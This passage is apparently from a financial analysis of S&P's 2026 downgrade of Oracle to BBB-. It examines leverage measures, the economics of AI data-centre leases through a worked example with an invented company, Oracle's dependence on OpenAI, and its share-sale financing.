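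For example, a company that owes $100 million at 5% and holds $40 million of cash has adjusted debt of $60 million and pays $5 million of interest a year. If it later owes $300 million at the same rate and holds the same cash, its adjusted debt rises 333%, to $260 million, while its annual interest rises 200%, to $15 million.

That removes the contradiction, but S&P's interest forecast may still be too low, because S&P made it before Oracle agreed to pay up to 8.65% on new bonds. Higher interest would leave Oracle with less cash and therefore more adjusted debt, though it would not directly change EBITDA.

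### How do other measures compare?

Moody's also raised its forecast. In September 2025 it expected leverage to reach 4x before EBITDA began to grow faster than debt, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle's AI deals bring revenue potential but raise credit concerns* (2025). By February 2026 it thought leverage could temporarily approach 5x. In November it put leverage above 4x for the year to August 2026, Eastmoney reported. Moody's normally adds leases to debt but doesn't subtract cash, which tends to make its ratio higher than S&P's for a company with as much cash as Oracle.

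In October 2025, Fitch forecast that Oracle's leverage would approach 3.5x in fiscal 2026 and fall meaningfully in fiscal 2028, according to Investing.com's *Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025). Fitch assumed that capital expenditure would peak at just over $40 billion in fiscal 2027, less than half of what Oracle now plans. In February 2026, Fitch said it could take negative action if leverage stayed above 3.5x, or above 4x including rents. Oracle's reported debt was 3.7 times EBITDA in May 2026, with share-based pay added back. If Fitch calculates leverage similarly, Oracle was already slightly above the 3.5x limit, though the limit applies only if leverage stays that high.

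| Measure | Ratio | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | 4.3x in May 2026 | All borrowings, without subtracting cash or adding leases |
| S&P | 3.6x in May 2026, peak of 4.4x forecast | Borrowings minus cash, plus leases that have started |
| Moody's | Above 4x in August 2026, possibly near 5x for a time | Borrowings plus leases that have started, normally without subtracting cash |
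| Fitch | Limits of 3.5x, or 4x with rents | Borrowings; the 4x limit also takes in leases |
| Dubitsky | 9.3x | Apparently borrowings plus leases that have not started |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Below 1x | Debt divided by EBITDA |

Oracle's large rivals could take on several times their present debt and still have lower leverage than Oracle on any of the rating agencies' measures.

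Dubitsky argues that Oracle's real leverage is 9.3x, which he considers typical of companies rated B or CCC, deep in junk. He points to $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of binding leases and equipment purchases. The full sum would be more than 14 times fiscal 2026 EBITDA, so he must have used a smaller sum or a higher EBITDA. Adding only the present value of the leases, $149 billion, to the debt gives $284 billion, or 9.4 times reported EBITDA, which is very close to his figure.

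If that is roughly how he did it, the recount isn't a valid measure of Oracle's leverage today, because it includes the cost of data centres that haven't opened but none of the income they are supposed to earn. Dubitsky also compares the result with the 3x he says an investment-grade rating requires, but S&P's limits for Oracle are higher and apply to a ratio that excludes unopened data centres.

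The figure is more useful as a worst case. Oracle has to pay the rent once the sites open, whether or not its customers pay for the computing power. If every site opened and none earned anything, leverage would be roughly 9x, even before Oracle borrowed more to buy the chips.

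## Why does S&P think renting out AI computing is riskier than selling software?

Debt was only part of S&P's reason for the downgrade. Although its forecast for Oracle's leverage in fiscal 2027 had improved, S&P had a lower opinion of the business that has to support the debt. Renting out AI computing takes far more money upfront than selling software, and S&P sees little to protect Oracle's profits from competitors.

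S&P scores a company's business and its finances separately, then combines the scores. Under its published method, a company with a "strong" business and debt of three to four times EBITDA usually gets a starting point of BBB. If the business is only "satisfactory", the next grade down, the starting point is either BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, or BB+, the highest junk rating. A weaker business score can therefore lower a company's rating by one or two notches even if its debt stays the same.

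S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating in 2022 over the Cerner debt, but in July 2026 it wrote that Oracle's expanding AI business itself "is increasing its overall credit risk", according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

### How quickly is Oracle's business changing?

S&P forecasts that cloud infrastructure will go from 27% of Oracle's revenue to almost 60% by fiscal 2028. If total revenue reaches the $144 billion that S&P's growth forecast implies, infrastructure revenue would grow from roughly $18 billion to $86 billion, while revenue from everything else Oracle sells would grow from about $49 billion to $58 billion. So S&P is worried about a riskier business outgrowing the software business within two years, rather than about the software business collapsing.

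In September 2025, Oracle set a target of $144 billion in cloud infrastructure sales by fiscal 2030, according to Ford (2025). That is about eight times the fiscal 2026 figure.

S&P Global (2026), the rating agency's parent company, published analysts' forecasts that cloud would make up about 51% of Oracle's sales in fiscal 2026 and as much as 86% by 2030. These shares are higher than the 27% because they include cloud applications, such as accounting programs that customers use over the internet. Those applications are software, so the 27% is a better guide to how much of Oracle depends on renting out computers. Fortune reported that Oracle's cloud infrastructure did not outsell its cloud applications until the quarter to November 2025.

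### When does the cash come back?

A company that buys an Oracle database usually builds its own programs on top of it. It then pays Oracle every year for support (fixes, updates and help) for software Oracle has already written. To leave, the company would have to move its records and rewrite or retest its programs, which is expensive and can go wrong. BTW Media calls these existing customers Oracle's deepest economic moat, meaning its best protection against competitors.

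To rent out AI computing, Oracle has to lease a building, buy the chips and get everything running before the customer can use it. Oracle then earns the money back over a contract of up to five years. When the contract ends, the customer can go elsewhere, and the chips are worth much less.

Larch, the invented software company, has an AI contract that brings in $25 million a year for five years. It first spends $70 million on chips, then $5 million a year to run them and $3 million a year on rent, which leaves $17 million of each year's revenue. Its software business keeps $7.50 of every $25 of revenue after running costs and equipment. The table compares the AI contract with software contracts that bring in the same revenue, before interest and taxes.

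| Running total of cash, $ million | AI computing | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service starts | −70 | 0 |
| After year 1 | −53 | 7.5 |
| After year 2 | −36 | 15 |
| After year 3 | −19 | 22.5 |
| After year 4 | −2 | 30 |
| After year 5 | +15 | 37.5 |

Larch gets its money back only in the fifth year. If the customer fails after three years, Larch is still $19 million short and has to find another customer for three-year-old chips. If it had agreed to a price 12% lower, it would have made no profit.

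The interest rate also matters a lot. If Larch borrows the $70 million at 5% and repays it as the cash comes in, it ends up with about $5 million, but at 7% it roughly breaks even.

Koharki reports from the 13 July call that S&P expects Oracle to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five" of its contracts. Larch's contract produces cash from its first year of service. Oracle's contracts probably take longer because a large contract starts in stages, and Oracle is still buying chips for the later stages when the early ones begin to earn revenue.

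### How profitable are Oracle's AI contracts?

S&P called the unit economics of AI infrastructure "opaque", according to PPC Land. Unit economics are what a single contract or data centre earns after all its costs.

In October 2025, Oracle told analysts that it expected a gross margin of 30% to 40% over the life of an AI contract. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, including the chips. Larch's contract has a gross margin of 12%. At 30%, it would earn $37.5 million over five years, as much as the software, but Larch would still have to pay for the chips before the customer paid for the service.

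If Oracle achieves that margin, its AI business could be quite good. But the target is a forecast for contracts that mostly have years to run, and gross margin excludes interest, which matters a lot for a company that borrows so much of what it spends.

The other hyperscalers provide little basis for comparison. In a later report on the six largest, S&P wrote that none had disclosed a figure for its return on AI investment, according to 鲍 in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, a Chinese financial news report. This gap is notable because rating analysts often see information that companies don't publish. S&P assumed that these companies probably know what they are doing and that their investments will pay off, so its forecasts for Oracle depend partly on trusting management.

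Alex Haissl, an analyst at the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn who recommends selling Oracle's shares, told Ranganathan that the market assumes the data centres will open on time and bring in the expected revenue and profit, and that he was "much more cautious about the economics". A year's delay alone, with its chips sitting unused, would cost Larch almost $5 million more in interest at 7%, a third of the contract's profit, while the chips got older.

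Oracle declined to comment for Ranganathan's article, but it had already responded to similar doubts. Kehring, then its finance chief, said Oracle would expand further "only when it meets our profitability requirements" and when capital was available on favourable terms, according to ITPro's *Oracle's huge AI spending has some investors worried*. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether Oracle is following it because the statement includes no figure for the profit required. Capital has also become more expensive since then, and a contract that was profitable with debt at 5% may not be profitable at the 7% or more that Oracle agreed to pay in November 2026.

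### What did S&P mean by "no moat"?

Koharki reports that on the July call, S&P described Oracle's new business model as a capital-intensive, "no moat business". A moat is a lasting advantage that stops competitors from taking a company's customers or forcing down its prices. Koharki asks how S&P can say this and still forecast rapid growth in revenue and profit.

The two views are compatible. When computing power is scarce, a supplier with no lasting advantage over its competitors can still sell everything it builds at a good price. It struggles when supply catches up with demand, because customers can then choose the cheapest offer.

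Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* gives Oracle a "narrow" moat. That rating covers the whole company, including its database business, so it doesn't contradict S&P's remark about the AI business.

S&P's main evidence of growing competition was that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had started leasing computing capacity to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, and to Alphabet, Google's parent. S&P thought Meta might do the same. Meta is also one of Oracle's cloud customers, so Oracle could both gain a competitor and lose some business.

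Reports disagree about how firm the SpaceX deals are. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described payments over three years, whereas PPC Land wrote that the deal was really a 180-day lease. The terms support both descriptions, because the original contract ran until May 2029, but after three months either side could end it with 90 days' notice, so only about six months were guaranteed.

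The companies have since made the deal much larger, as *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found by comparing their filings. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, also by Cape Fear Advisors, sets out the terms of the Google contract.

| SpaceX's customer | Monthly fee at full capacity | Contract runs until | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | November 2026 |
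| Anthropic, October 2026 terms | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | April and May 2027, for two agreements |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | about April 2027 |

At full capacity, Anthropic and Google would pay SpaceX about $48 billion a year, more than two and a half times what Oracle's infrastructure business earned in fiscal 2026. SpaceX signed its first contract with Anthropic only in May 2026, so a company with enough money and chips can become a major supplier within months. This supports S&P's remark about the moat.

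*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had spare capacity partly because it struggled to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites. Anthropic rented the whole site anyway. This suggests that AI companies will readily use chips that someone else installed for another purpose, which makes it harder for Oracle to charge extra for its own.

Some of this evidence also favors Oracle. Even SpaceX had trouble getting its sites to work together, which suggests that building and running them takes skill, and Morningstar notes that Oracle delivered more than 1.2 gigawatts of capacity in fiscal 2026. But this skill probably protects Oracle less than having twenty years of a customer's records in an Oracle database does.

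Oracle's customers have signed for longer than SpaceX's, so Oracle is better protected for now. But if Anthropic or Google gives three months' notice and leaves SpaceX, SpaceX could offer hundreds of thousands of chips to other customers, including Oracle's.

### Why would Oracle suffer more in a downturn?

S&P argued that Oracle would do worse than other hyperscalers if demand for AI computing fell, because Oracle relies more on outside customers and has less money to fall back on. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use spare machines for their own products. Google, for example, can run its search engine and AI models on them. Oracle's own software could not fill data centres designed for OpenAI.

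A large company's own demand doesn't always use up the computing capacity it builds. SpaceX had its own AI models to train and still ended up renting out Colossus 1. If several large companies built too much, they could all rent out their spare capacity at once, and Oracle would have to compete with them.

The difference in financial strength between Oracle and the other big cloud and AI companies is clearer. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, February 2026) put Oracle's capital expenditure at 86% of sales, compared with 54% at Meta, 47% at Microsoft, 46% at Alphabet and 25% at Amazon. Google had about $73 billion of free cash flow last year, according to The Next Web.

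The hyperscalers are spending that cash quickly, and S&P Global Ratings does not expect free operating cash flow at the six largest to recover until 2029. In a downturn, the main advantage of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would therefore be their low debt, which would let them borrow to keep spending, or cut their prices, for longer than Oracle could.

S&P generally assumes in its forecasts that revenue growth will speed up and spending growth will slow in 2028. If that happens later than expected, the delay will probably affect the whole industry, and Oracle would be competing for money and customers with companies that can wait longer.

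### How strong is demand now?

S&P accepts that demand is strong. It noted that Oracle's backlog kept growing even after Oracle began asking customers to pay in advance. Customers would be less likely to accept that if they had plenty of other suppliers.

Oracle's revenue grew 17% in fiscal 2026, a record, according to Ranganathan. In the quarter to May 2026 it grew 21%, and cloud revenue grew 47%, Morningstar reports. The Next Web says cloud revenue grew 93% in that quarter, but that figure must be for infrastructure alone. Infrastructure revenue grew 77% over the fiscal year, so its growth was already speeding up by that quarter, and that growth reached 121% in the quarter to August.

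This growth shows that customers want the capacity as soon as Oracle can open it. It is weaker evidence about profit, because revenue would rise just as quickly even if Oracle had priced the contracts too low.

Other suppliers' customers are also short of computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term contracts don't cover all its needs, so it also buys more expensive short-term capacity, $5 billion of it in a single quarter. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if Anthropic left, it could easily find other customers for the capacity. SpaceX has since reported its first profit as a public company, thanks to its AI business, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). So suppliers can make money in this market, at least while chips are scarce.

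S&P doubts that demand for AI computing will stay this strong. It could fall if the leading AI developers can't raise more money, or if they stop charging customers less than the service costs to provide. Businesses could also spend less on AI if it doesn't earn them enough.

Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on AI infrastructure over a decade, or about $52 billion a year, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, Parekh reports. That revenue is growing very fast, but Anthropic will need either much more of it or continued help from investors to pay for all this computing.

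S&P expects these risks to matter when contracts come up for renewal, because Oracle will then have to accept the market price for its older chips and leased buildings. S&P does not think the risks are hurting the industry's economics today.

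## Why do OpenAI and the long leases worry S&P most?

OpenAI accounted for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog in May 2026, and S&P called it a "key credit risk" for Oracle, The Decoder reports. Oracle's data centre leases add to that risk because they run for 15 to 19 years, while its AI customers have signed up for five years at most.

### How much of Oracle's revenue will come from OpenAI?

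Most of the $319 billion, which is half of $638 billion, probably comes from a single contract. According to Cyprus Mail, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. That month, Moody's pointed out risks in $300 billion of new Oracle contracts, without naming the customers.

Oracle doesn't disclose which customers make up its backlog, so outsiders have to estimate OpenAI's share. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer supplies more than 10% of its revenue, but Dubitsky notes that no such rule covers the backlog. Dubitsky estimates OpenAI's share at about 45% of the $664 billion that Oracle reported for August 2026. That is lower than S&P's estimate of half in May, but OpenAI's contract may not have shrunk, because a $300 billion contract would be 47% of the May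 total and 45% of the August total.

Oracle expects to turn 13% of the $664 billion, or about $86 billion, into revenue within a year. The other $578 billion comes later, and much of it depends on unfinished buildings. Dubitsky writes that only one of Oracle's five flagship campuses is running, with about 8% of the planned capacity.

S&P expects OpenAI's share of Oracle's actual revenue to grow as these sites open. Dubitsky quotes S&P as saying that OpenAI could supply more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028, and a larger share by fiscal 2030. On S&P's growth forecast, that means OpenAI would pay Oracle more than $48 billion in fiscal 2028, over half of Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue.

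Oracle uses standard accounting language to caution investors that its RPO figures rest on judgement and that "actual results may differ", so the caution doesn't indicate how likely OpenAI is to pay. Dubitsky also suspects that customers may be able to end their contracts in circumstances where Oracle couldn't end its leases. Accounting rules limit how common such contracts can be, because a company generally can't include in RPO any years in which the customer can leave without a substantial penalty. But a customer might still be able to leave if Oracle delivers late. In February 2026, Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported that shortages of labour and equipment had already delayed some of Oracle's sites.

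### What happens if OpenAI stops paying?

PPC Land describes how S&P thinks trouble at OpenAI could reach Oracle:

1. OpenAI's models fall behind its competitors', or investors lose their enthusiasm for AI in general. OpenAI then can't raise the money it needs.
2. OpenAI stops paying Oracle.
3. Oracle still owes rent on the data centres and may be unable to get out of the leases.
4. Oracle looks for new tenants, who may agree only to worse terms.

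S&P is tracking how much OpenAI has promised to pay data-centre operators and chip makers, and treats this as a sign of OpenAI's prospects and market share. The measure is hard to interpret because OpenAI makes large commitments when it expects to grow, but each one adds another supplier to pay from the same funds.

OpenAI could hurt Oracle without going bankrupt, by asking to pay less or to take the capacity more slowly. Oracle would find it hard to refuse, because it pays the same rent on a data centre whether it is empty or full.

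A rough calculation suggests that Oracle has little room to absorb the loss of OpenAI's payments. On the earlier estimates for fiscal 2028, Oracle would have about $285 billion of adjusted debt and need $65 billion of adjusted EBITDA to keep leverage at 4.4x. If OpenAI supplied a third of that EBITDA and then stopped paying, EBITDA would fall to about $43 billion and leverage would rise to 6.6x. Oracle would have to replace more than 90% of the lost earnings to get back to S&P's 4.5x limit. It could reduce the damage by cancelling chip orders, but only for sites it hadn't yet equipped.

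Dubitsky calculates that Oracle's AI buildout would fall $172 billion short if customers paid 75% of what they had promised, and $514 billion short if they paid 25%. These figures imply that the buildout would only about break even if every customer paid in full, and that each unpaid dollar would cost Oracle a full dollar. That looks too pessimistic, because Oracle could rent some of the capacity to someone else and wouldn't have to buy chips for a customer that had already failed. But the calculation is more accurate for the rent Oracle owes, which it can't cut in the same way.

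### Why are 15-year leases and five-year contracts a problem?

Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst, told Ranganathan that the mismatch between the leases and the customer contracts is an "absolutely key risk". He said Oracle can keep paying its landlords only if demand for AI in several years is at least as strong as it is today.

Larch, the invented software company, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its AI start-up customer has signed for five years, but Larch's lease runs for 15. Larch still owes $3 million a year, or $30 million in total, for the other ten years and can't know what anyone will pay for the building then.

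Suppose the start-up leaves after five years. The chips are worn out, and Larch rents the empty building to someone else. Larch made a $15 million profit on the start-up's contract, before interest. The table shows how much of that profit would be left after the full 15 years.

| Rent Larch receives in years 6 to 15 ($ million a year) | Gain or loss on the lease ($ million) | Profit after 15 years ($ million) |
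|---|---|---|
| 4 | +10 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | −15 | 0 |
| 0 | −30 | −15 |

If rents halve, Larch loses everything it made on the contract, even though the start-up paid every bill. Larch could instead buy new chips and sell computing power again, but it would need tens of millions of dollars upfront and a customer willing to sign. The start-up might also renew, but it would know that Larch owes the rent either way and could use that to bargain for a lower price.

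Oracle will owe $260 billion of rent on leases that have not yet started. If it pays that rent evenly over 17 years, five-year customer contracts would cover about $76 billion. The remaining $184 billion would fall due after those contracts end, and Oracle has no customers signed up for that period.

Oracle probably accepted this arrangement because developers want long leases and AI companies want shorter contracts. A developer borrows heavily to build a data centre, and its lenders want a reliable tenant for long enough to get their money back. An AI company doesn't know how much computing power it will need in ten years. Oracle signs the long lease and sells the short contract, so it could still owe rent after the contract ends. Dubitsky fairly describes OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating", though Oracle also runs the computers.

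A long lease can also help Oracle. If sites with enough electricity stay scarce, rents will rise while Oracle keeps paying the old price, as in the first row of the table. Oracle would then make money on the second and third customers in each building.

But if demand falls, leasing leaves Oracle with fewer options than owning would. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, told Ranganathan that leasing saves money upfront, but that a company can't sell a leased data centre or pledge it as security for a loan.

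### Can OpenAI afford its contract?

OpenAI is growing quickly and losing a lot of money. It told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界 citing the Wall Street Journal. That is a loss of $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter.

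*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. This is larger than the adjusted loss because it includes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Neither figure measures OpenAI's cash burn.

The Oracle contract is very large compared with this revenue. OpenAI would pay Oracle more than $48 billion in fiscal 2028, or over $12 billion a quarter, which is more than its entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if OpenAI's revenue tripled from that quarter's pace, to $120 billion a year, the Oracle payments would be at least 40% of it. OpenAI also has to pay other suppliers, and in February 2026 Lichtenberg and Roytburg put its total obligations at more than $1 trillion.

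So OpenAI has to grow several times over, keep raising money from investors, or do some of both. Its recent growth makes the first plausible. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said its business with companies doubled in the third quarter and now brings in more than half of its revenue, 金融界 reported. This growth is also some evidence against the worry that OpenAI is losing its lead, although Landymore writes that it has gradually lost ground to Anthropic.

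Investors have reason to be careful with OpenAI's own numbers. In autumn 2026, the company told them its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion. That was nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to Landymore. S&P's view of Oracle depends partly on how much OpenAI will earn, so a correction of that size matters to Oracle's lenders too.

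Raising money has become harder. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon. The round closed in March at $122 billion, valuing OpenAI at $852 billion, according to *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's reporting.

OpenAI then tried to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn. By 6 November it had received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

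Dubitsky treats the $11 billion as the final result, but Reuters describes it as the first part of the round. 杨 reported that the total could still reach $20 billion. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report of a higher total, which may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December and said OpenAI had given investors more time to commit.

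OpenAI can probably pay its bills for now. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover eleven quarters of adjusted losses at the latest rate, if investors paid all of it in cash. The new valuation is also almost 50% higher than the one in March. The greater risk is that OpenAI's bills will grow when Oracle's new sites open. OpenAI is having trouble raising $30 billion now, and it may not be able to raise several times that in 2028.

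Much depends on OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, which it has postponed to the first half of 2027. Anthropic raised at least $81 billion in its stock market debut in November, so public investors are willing to fund an AI developer on the scale OpenAI needs. But they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion it had first expected, and one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from the sale. The Decoder reported that SoftBank had to reduce a loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders found the shares hard to value.

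Oracle publicly defended OpenAI in February 2026, writing on social media that it remained "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments." Oracle's shares fell almost 3% that day, and one venture capitalist compared the wording to what a bank says during a run, according to Fortune (2026). But the cost of insuring Oracle's debt fell 17%, probably because Oracle planned to raise part of that year's funding by selling shares, which protects lenders at shareholders' expense.

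### What protects Oracle if OpenAI fails?

Customers' prepayments are the most certain protection, because Oracle already has the money. PPC Land reports that S&P counted them in Oracle's favour because they bring the company's spending closer to its income. But they mainly pay for chips, and do little to cover the $184 billion of rent due after the first contracts end.

Prepayments may also be smallest on OpenAI's contract, where Oracle needs them most. S&P wrote that recent contracts had begun to require them, but OpenAI signed its $300 billion contract in 2025. Unless the companies have since changed the terms, much of that contract may not require payment upfront.

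If Dubitsky is right that OpenAI accounts for 45% of the August backlog, Oracle's other customers account for about $365 billion of it. They include Meta, which has far more cash than OpenAI. Oracle would therefore probably survive losing OpenAI, and its database customers would go on paying for support. But the other customers in the backlog have contracted for their own capacity, so only Oracle's profit from them would help cover the rent on OpenAI's empty buildings.

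Fitch has argued that Oracle could use the data centres for other cloud work. This is plausible for the buildings and their power supply, and another AI company might take a whole site, as Anthropic did with SpaceX's Colossus 1. Oracle would find it harder to fill one with ordinary cloud customers. A bank running its accounts in the cloud needs a tiny fraction of a site like Abilene, and it may not need AI chips.

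The strength of Fitch's argument depends on why OpenAI fails. If a competitor takes OpenAI's customers, it will need more computing power and may want the same buildings. Oracle could then lose some months of revenue and have to accept a lower price, but it would have a potential customer.

If OpenAI fails because investors stop funding AI or businesses stop paying for it, other AI developers will be cutting back too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Samsung executives in October 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth in demand, according to a Korean newspaper report that Dubitsky cites. Altman has an interest in making OpenAI sound important. But if he is even roughly right, Anthropic would be the only obvious replacement for OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer, and it would face the same shortage of money.

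The Decoder reported that S&P thinks the balance sheets of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also be seriously damaged if OpenAI collapsed. Oracle might then be looking for tenants at the same time as those companies.

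## Why did S&P keep Oracle at investment grade with a stable outlook?

Despite these risks, S&P cut Oracle only to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, because it expects the AI business to earn more as data centres open and believes Oracle will sell shares if necessary to stay investment grade. Moody's and Fitch rate Oracle one notch higher, while Koharki and Dubitsky think S&P has been too generous.

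### What is S&P waiting for?

S&P expects Oracle to make steady progress towards profit as capacity opens, PPC Land reports, even though its debt and cash flow will look stretched for the next two years. S&P also expects Oracle to cover its cash deficits with a mix of debt and new shares. In S&P's main forecast, leverage peaks just below the level that would trigger another downgrade, so Oracle keeps its rating. S&P called an upgrade unlikely in that time.

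S&P was blunter on its 13 July investor call, "Oracle Downgrade Explained". Koharki reports that S&P conceded Oracle's credit metrics are not investment grade today, and described Oracle and SpaceX as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade". Oracle keeps the rating because S&P expects its AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years. Until then, S&P said, it is "still giving the company time to prove their business case".

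Under S&P's published method, a company with debt of four to five times EBITDA normally starts at BB+ if its business is strong, or BB if its business is satisfactory. Both are junk ratings. S&P can then adjust the result, for example for how carefully management controls debt, and can give weight to forecasts for later years. Oracle's debt is forecast to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA, so it probably needs at least one of these allowances to reach BBB-.

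S&P's timetable leaves little room for delay. It expects Oracle's overall free operating cash flow to be positive in fiscal 2029, the third year of a contract that starts in fiscal 2027. A contract that starts a year later doesn't reach its third year until fiscal 2030. If many sites open late, Oracle could miss S&P's date even if every customer pays in full.

### What has Oracle done to show its commitment?

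Oracle has said on earnings calls that it will preserve its investment-grade rating. S&P believes it is "firmly committed" to this, and its main evidence is the financing plan that Oracle announced on Sunday 1 February 2026. Oracle planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it from shareholders:

| Source of money | Amount ($ billion) | Does Oracle have to repay it? |
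|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 25 | Yes |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 5 | No, it turns into common stock |
| Common stock, sold through an at-the-market programme | up to 20 | No |

An at-the-market programme lets a company sell new shares gradually at the current market price. Oracle could spread its sales over months, but it couldn't know in advance how many shares it would have to sell.

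Oracle sold the bonds the next day. Its debt had been trading like junk for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026), but the sale drew record demand because investors were relieved that Oracle would not borrow the whole amount. An analyst quoted in FI Desk's *Investor Demand* had not expected Oracle to act so early, and thought the company now recognised that renting out AI chips would require new money from shareholders.

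S&P similarly said in July that Oracle's financial policy was more conservative than a year earlier, citing the share sales and customer prepayments. But it still described the $20 billion common stock sale as planned, so part of its evidence for Oracle's commitment was a sale Oracle had not yet completed.

Oracle also kept paying dividends, which cost $5.8 billion in fiscal 2026, almost a quarter of the $25 billion it planned to raise from shareholders. A company that put its rating first would probably have stopped the dividend before selling so many new shares.

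### Why do lenders want Oracle to sell shares?

If a company fails, lenders have first claim on whatever is left, and shareholders get only the remainder. Money from shareholders therefore protects lenders from losses. The company also owes no interest on that money.

Larch, the invented software company, runs a $50 million cash deficit in the year it buys its chips. Suppose its AI customer then fails, the chips turn out to be worthless, and Larch's lenders have to sell the company for three times its $40 million of EBITDA. The table shows what the lenders get back if Larch borrowed all $50 million, and what they get back if it raised half by selling shares.

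| $ million | All borrowed | Half from new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 150 | 125 |
| Leverage | 3.75x | 3.1x |
| Sale price of the company | 120 | 120 |
| Lenders' loss | 30 | 5 |
| Lenders get back, per dollar lent | 80 cents | 96 cents |

The new shareholders lose their entire $25 million in this example. They accept that risk because, as part owners, they gain if the AI business succeeds, whereas lenders only get their money back with interest. North Carolina's treasurer, Brad Briner, whose office invests public pension money, made this complaint to Ranganathan about Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison. Briner said Ellison had bet the company a few times before and the bets had worked, but "it's always uncomfortable for bond investors".

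Selling shares is less reliable protection than it looks, because the share price tends to fall when lenders get worried. Ranganathan reported in early August that Oracle's shares had halved since June, to $129. At that price, Oracle would have to sell about 155 million shares to raise $20 billion, twice as many as it would have needed to sell in June.

### Is S&P rewarding a promise?

On 19 November 2026, Dubitsky wrote that S&P had indicated that week that it was keeping Oracle at investment grade partly because of the company's "commitment to investment grade". He says a company only has to promise to keep its rating and the agencies will go along with it. He thinks Oracle's ratings are six notches too high.

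He quotes only those few words from S&P, but they match what it wrote in July. S&P's method allows for this because a company's financial policy is one of the things it scores. That score is useful because two companies with the same debt can be quite different risks if one will sell shares to repay lenders and the other will borrow more to buy back its own shares.

So it matters whether Oracle's promise is believable. Oracle sold the preferred stock in February and more common stock in November, and both sales reduced existing shareholders' percentage ownership. David Brown of Neuberger Berman, an investment firm that holds Oracle's bonds, told Ranganathan that Oracle had the most strained balance sheet in its sector but was committed to staying investment grade and would manage its debts accordingly. Brown's firm benefits if other investors share his confidence, but it would also lose money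 if he were wrong.

Oracle's history is less encouraging. S&P cut its rating in 2022 and again in 2026, and both times Oracle could accept the lower rating without losing investment grade. Another cut would take it from BBB- to junk. Oracle has never been this close to junk in S&P's ratings, so there is little evidence of what it would give up to stay out of it.

The promise may also conflict with Oracle's later promise to limit fundraising. In July, S&P expected Oracle to raise more capital over the next two to three years, and to sell shares after 2026 if its finances weakened enough to threaten the rating. At its investor day on 28 October, Oracle said it would limit further fundraising to $20 billion until 2030, according to the Austrian news report *Oracle beruhigt Anleger mit Cashflow-Prognose* (trend.at, 2026). Oracle raised the $20 billion within days, and on 20 November called this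 its "final capital raise" for the current round of investment.

If everything goes to plan, Oracle can keep both promises. If it doesn't, Oracle will have to choose between selling the extra shares S&P is counting on and keeping to its limit on share sales. It would probably break the limit, because a junk rating would make all its later borrowing harder. But it would then be selling shares, probably at a low price, to investors it had just told it wouldn't sell any more.

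Ellison has also pledged to support the merger of the media companies Skydance and Warner Brothers. Dubitsky describes this pledge as another promise made to preserve a credit rating, and thinks that it and Oracle's own need to sell shares could together push down Oracle's share price. Ellison might have to sell Oracle shares to honour the pledge, depending on how much money the merged company needs.

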